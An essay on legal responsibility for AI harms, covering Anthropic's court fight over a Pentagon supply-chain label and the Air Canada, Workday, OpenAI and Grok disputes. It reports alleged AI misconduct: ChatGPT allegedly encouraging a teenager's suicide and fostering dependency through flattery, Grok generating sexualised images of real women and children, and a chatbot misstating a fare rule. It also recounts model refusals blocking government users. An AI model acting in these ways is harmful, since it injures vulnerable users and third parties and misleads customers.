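The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In June the Pentagon reconsidered and reaffirmed the designation, and Anthropic challenged that decision too, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

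On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, as finding "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed the kind of national security risk the 2018 law covers. That law defines the risk more broadly than section 3252 because it refers to "any person", not just an adversary.

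According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. It concluded that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

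Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse's summary indicates that she disagreed about the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and she evidently thought it did not cover Anthropic. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and had seen no sign of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao had worried more about the model itself, which Rao called "a fundamental black box."

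The two rulings conflict only in part, because they concern different statutes and different orders. The appeals court reviewed Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also reviewed a government-wide federal ban and the order to contractors, which the Pentagon conceded it had no statutory authority to issue. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains the exclusion much better than those wider penalties. But the courts disagree about whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or to the criticism, and about whether it treated Anthropic fairly.

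The majority's point about built-in restrictions could also affect OpenAI, whose protections depend on its models and filters refusing some requests. If refusals can make a supplier a security risk, OpenAI's safety stack lasts only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it. OpenAI's position differs from Anthropic's because the Pentagon agreed to the stack in advance. But a future secretary might still treat a refusal at a bad moment as a security risk, and judges who follow this ruling would probably defer to him.

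### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

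Until then, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban. Other parts of the government have not treated Anthropic as a saboteur. In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its newer model. Lin also cited news reports indicating that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos.

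If Anthropic wins, it will regain the right to compete for military work, but the Pentagon can still insist on "all lawful purposes" and buy from companies that accept that term. Neither case is about whether the government may use AI to search records it has bought about Americans. Unless Congress or a court decides that question, the Pentagon's lawyers and its suppliers' engineers will keep deciding it.

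## Whom companies hold responsible after harm

A company that leaves an ethical choice to others before releasing a product is giving an opinion about who should decide. If the product then hurts someone and the company names another party as responsible, it is making a claim about who must pay damages, which a judge can reject. In four disputes since 2022, companies have said responsibility lay with the chatbot itself, business customers, a user who died, and users who harmed someone else.

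Courts also decide whether a particular defendant is liable, which is a narrower question than who ought to have made the decision. Two parties can be liable for the same loss, so a company may have to pay even if it is right that someone else was at fault.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

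In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The quoted phrase is his paraphrase of an argument that the airline never explained, though people often attribute the wording to Air Canada. Taken literally, the argument would also excuse the airline when a call-centre worker quoted the wrong fare.

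Air Canada's better argument was that the right answer was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know which part of the website to believe, and that the airline had not explained why they should have to check one part against another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

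The case is a weak precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, pointed out that an employee represented Air Canada, and it is unclear whether that employee was a lawyer. Apparently nobody gave evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. If an outside firm built it, Air Canada might have recovered the money from that firm, but it would still have had to pay Moffatt.

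### Workday and the employers who use its software

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday says employers decide whether to turn on its AI features and their recruiters decide whom to reject. This is partly right, because employers remain liable for discriminatory hiring whatever software they buy. The dispute is over whether Workday can be liable as well.

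US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software vendor can count as an agent if employers hand it a task they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, without the knowledge of the employers using it. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew. If the vendor were not liable either, it seemed that nobody would be. Lin concluded that Workday's reading of the law would let companies avoid liability by saying they had handed the decision to someone else, or to AI.

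The judge did not treat every software company as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's software, by contrast, recommends some candidates and rejects others. This seems a sensible way to treat the claim that software is only a tool, since whether that is true depends on what the program does.

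Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intentionally discriminated. Mobley could still argue disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

Workday next argued that it does not "recommend" applicants. Lin quoted Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday had also told the court that one feature rates an applicant's match with a job as strong, good, fair or low. Lin let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, subject to a stricter review of the evidence later. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive (2026) reported. She has since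 allowed claims under California law to proceed, partly because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, which it says could include millions of applicants. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people who joined. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

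Workday's best point is the number of employers that never used the features, because a feature that is off cannot have rejected anyone. The similar outcomes are much weaker evidence, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. The important question is whether this happened to older applicants more often where the features were on. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not record it. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members would have to sue individually, and probably few of them could afford to.

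### OpenAI and the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his family sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

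In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, the company said that Raine had shown signs of risk for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people. The denial of causation is OpenAI's best argument, because all three claims against it fail if ChatGPT did not contribute to the death.

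The passage that caused the most anger was OpenAI's fallback argument that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause, it was Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Futurism). The company cited its terms of use, which require people under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or to get around its protections. eMarketer's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* adds that users also agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers "as a sole source of truth or factual information".

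Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing. He said OpenAI was blaming everyone else and even arguing that Raine had broken its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The two parts of OpenAI's defence are difficult to reconcile. If ChatGPT suggested help more than 100 times, it repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it hard to call what was happening unforeseeable. The rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm also places the most responsibility on people in crisis, who are the least likely to be guided by a contract.

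A California court has since brought many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one coordinated proceeding. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expected them to be added to the proceeding.

OpenAI has made a related argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman suing the company says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. People are not usually liable for a stranger's crime they had no reason to expect, so much will depend on what the gunman typed and how OpenAI's systems classified it. Those systems had flagged the shooter before the Canadian attack.

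### The states' lawsuits

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on the same day in October. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge sent its case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts may therefore rule differently on much the same claims.

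The eight new suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix write that the suits also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

A misuse defence is much less useful here, because a state that claims a company misled parents about safety does not have to show that any particular child followed the rules. According to the complaints, some of the safeguards are also easy to get around. If that is true, OpenAI should have expected people to do so.

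### Grok and the people who typed the requests

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Grok often produced the images and posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

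xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. Musk, who controls the company, wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he added that Grok generates images "only according to user requests".

This argument has some merit. A man who asks for a fake nude picture of a colleague knows what he is doing, and he would be to blame if he had made it with ordinary photo-editing software. But the comparison with uploading fails because Grok created these pictures, whereas an uploaded picture already exists. Grok is more like the hiring software in Lin's ruling than the spreadsheet, although her ruling concerned a different area of law.

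xAI could also stop it. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tool on the site to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. The company could presumably have set that limit before releasing the feature.

Regulators acted against the companies. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general then demanded that xAI stop making and distributing such images, and the European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. These first steps were not findings of liability, but none of the authorities treated punishing users as enough.

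In the United States, X might invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for information "provided by another" party. That protection probably doesn't cover a picture Grok generates, even at a user's request. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request if the images were published without consent.

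### Laws against blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. When an AI system allegedly caused harm, anyone who developed, modified or used it can no longer argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

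AB 316 would rule out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. It also prevents defendants in California from using the simplest version of the responsibility gap as a legal defense. But they may still present evidence about what caused the harm, what they could have foreseen and who else was at fault. The law therefore hardly affects Workday, OpenAI or xAI, since each of them says that people or other companies are responsible. It may even encourage this argument, because a lawyer who cannot blame the model has more reason to look for a person to blame.

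A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen what its model would do. This is close to the forbidden argument, but it makes the court look at what the company tested and knew rather than at how independent the machine was.

### Product liability and foreseeable misuse

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

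Foreseeable use includes many kinds of misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so the maker of a flimsy chair cannot escape liability by labelling it "for sitting only". In California, misuse defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and courts then treat it as the sole cause of the injury. Lesser fault by the user reduces the damages. If a jury sets damages at $100,000 and assigns the user 30 per cent of the fault, the manufacturer pays $70,000.

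The important word in OpenAI's list is therefore "unforeseeable". OpenAI's own terms of use may weaken that defence, because a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it.

Whether a chatbot counts as a product is less settled. Courts have traditionally applied product liability rules to physical goods and have been reluctant to extend them to the ideas in a book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's death proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the question to other courts.

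### The European rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who claim that someone's fault led an AI system to harm them. It gave the example of someone discriminated against in hiring that uses AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's output, which outsiders can rarely prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

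A revised Product Liability Directive remains in force. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an overpriced air ticket or a lost chance of a job. Europeans with claims like Moffatt's or Mobley's would therefore have to rely on other laws. The withdrawn directive might have made those claims easier to prove.

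### What terms of use can transfer

Terms of use bind only people who agreed to them, and many victims never did. Most of the women in Grok's pictures, for example, had no dealings with xAI. Raine's parents are suing for their own loss. Raine himself was 16, and minors in California can generally cancel their contracts.

xAI tried to rely on its terms anyway when Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued it in New York in January over sexualised images of her. It sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her claim there.

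Even an adult user may not have legally agreed to a company's terms. Bot Mutiny reports that, in an unrelated case about subscription renewals, a federal judge found that the notice of terms on Grok's sign-up page was not reasonably conspicuous and refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. Even when an agreement is valid, California's courts have since the 1960s refused to let sellers use contract terms to escape strict liability for injuries from defective products.

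Terms work better between businesses. An employer that buys hiring software can read the contract, negotiate it, test the product and switch features off. The employer and the vendor can also agree that one will cover the other's losses if somebody sues. That agreement only settles which company finally pays, and a rejected applicant can still sue either one.

Payment is only one possible response to harm. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) analyse AI supply chains using the four responses in their paper's title, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, and argue that a party's position and power in the chain affect which response it can get. A liability clause mainly concerns reparation, but preventing harm requires someone to change the product or enforce the rules.

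A usage policy can help prevent harm if the company enforces it, as OpenAI did when it suspended the maker of an AI teddy bear. It does much less if the company first relies on it in court. OpenAI could have used its ban on self-harm as grounds to end a conversation, alert a parent or call in a human reviewer. If OpenAI only cites the ban afterwards, it shifts the blame to the user while still controlling how the product behaves.

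Misuse can still be a good defence. An adult who deliberately defeats a safeguard to hurt someone deserves most of the blame, and a company that took reasonable care may deserve none. But a rule fairly shifts responsibility to users only if they could understand and follow it, and a distressed 16-year-old may not be able to. The argument that adults should choose for themselves does not help here either, since even Altman put safety ahead of freedom for teenagers.

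### Why a legal defence is weak evidence of a company's ethics

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family of the teenager who died and wrote that "because we are a defendant in this case, we are required to respond". The company might therefore say that the lawsuit left it little choice, and that its filing doesn't mean it thinks the teenager was to blame.

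A company that is sued has to respond, and the form of its response is partly convention. Defendants in California risk losing a defence if they leave it out of their answer, so lawyers tend to include every defence that might apply, even if some contradict others. A company can argue that its product caused no harm and also that, if it did, the user's misuse was responsible, without having to believe both. Air Canada, in a dispute over a few hundred dollars, formally denied "each and every" one of Moffatt's allegations, although its representative had earlier admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words".

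A company's actions outside court can conflict with its arguments in court. After the Raines sued, OpenAI added controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress. These changes are hard to reconcile with the view that the problem was a user who broke the rules. They may also have been meant to limit future lawsuits, so they are weak evidence about the company's ethics.

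A company still chooses how hard to press a defence and whether to settle. OpenAI could have based its defence on causation without accusing Raine of misuse. The accusation suggests that OpenAI cared more about lowering its risk of losing than about the family's feelings, but it is weaker evidence of whom OpenAI thinks should protect teenagers who use ChatGPT.

Companies' voluntary statements are better evidence of whom they hold responsible than their legal defenses are. Workday told potential customers that its software makes recommendations, and later told a court that the software does not. Musk placed responsibility on Grok's users before any lawsuit required him to.
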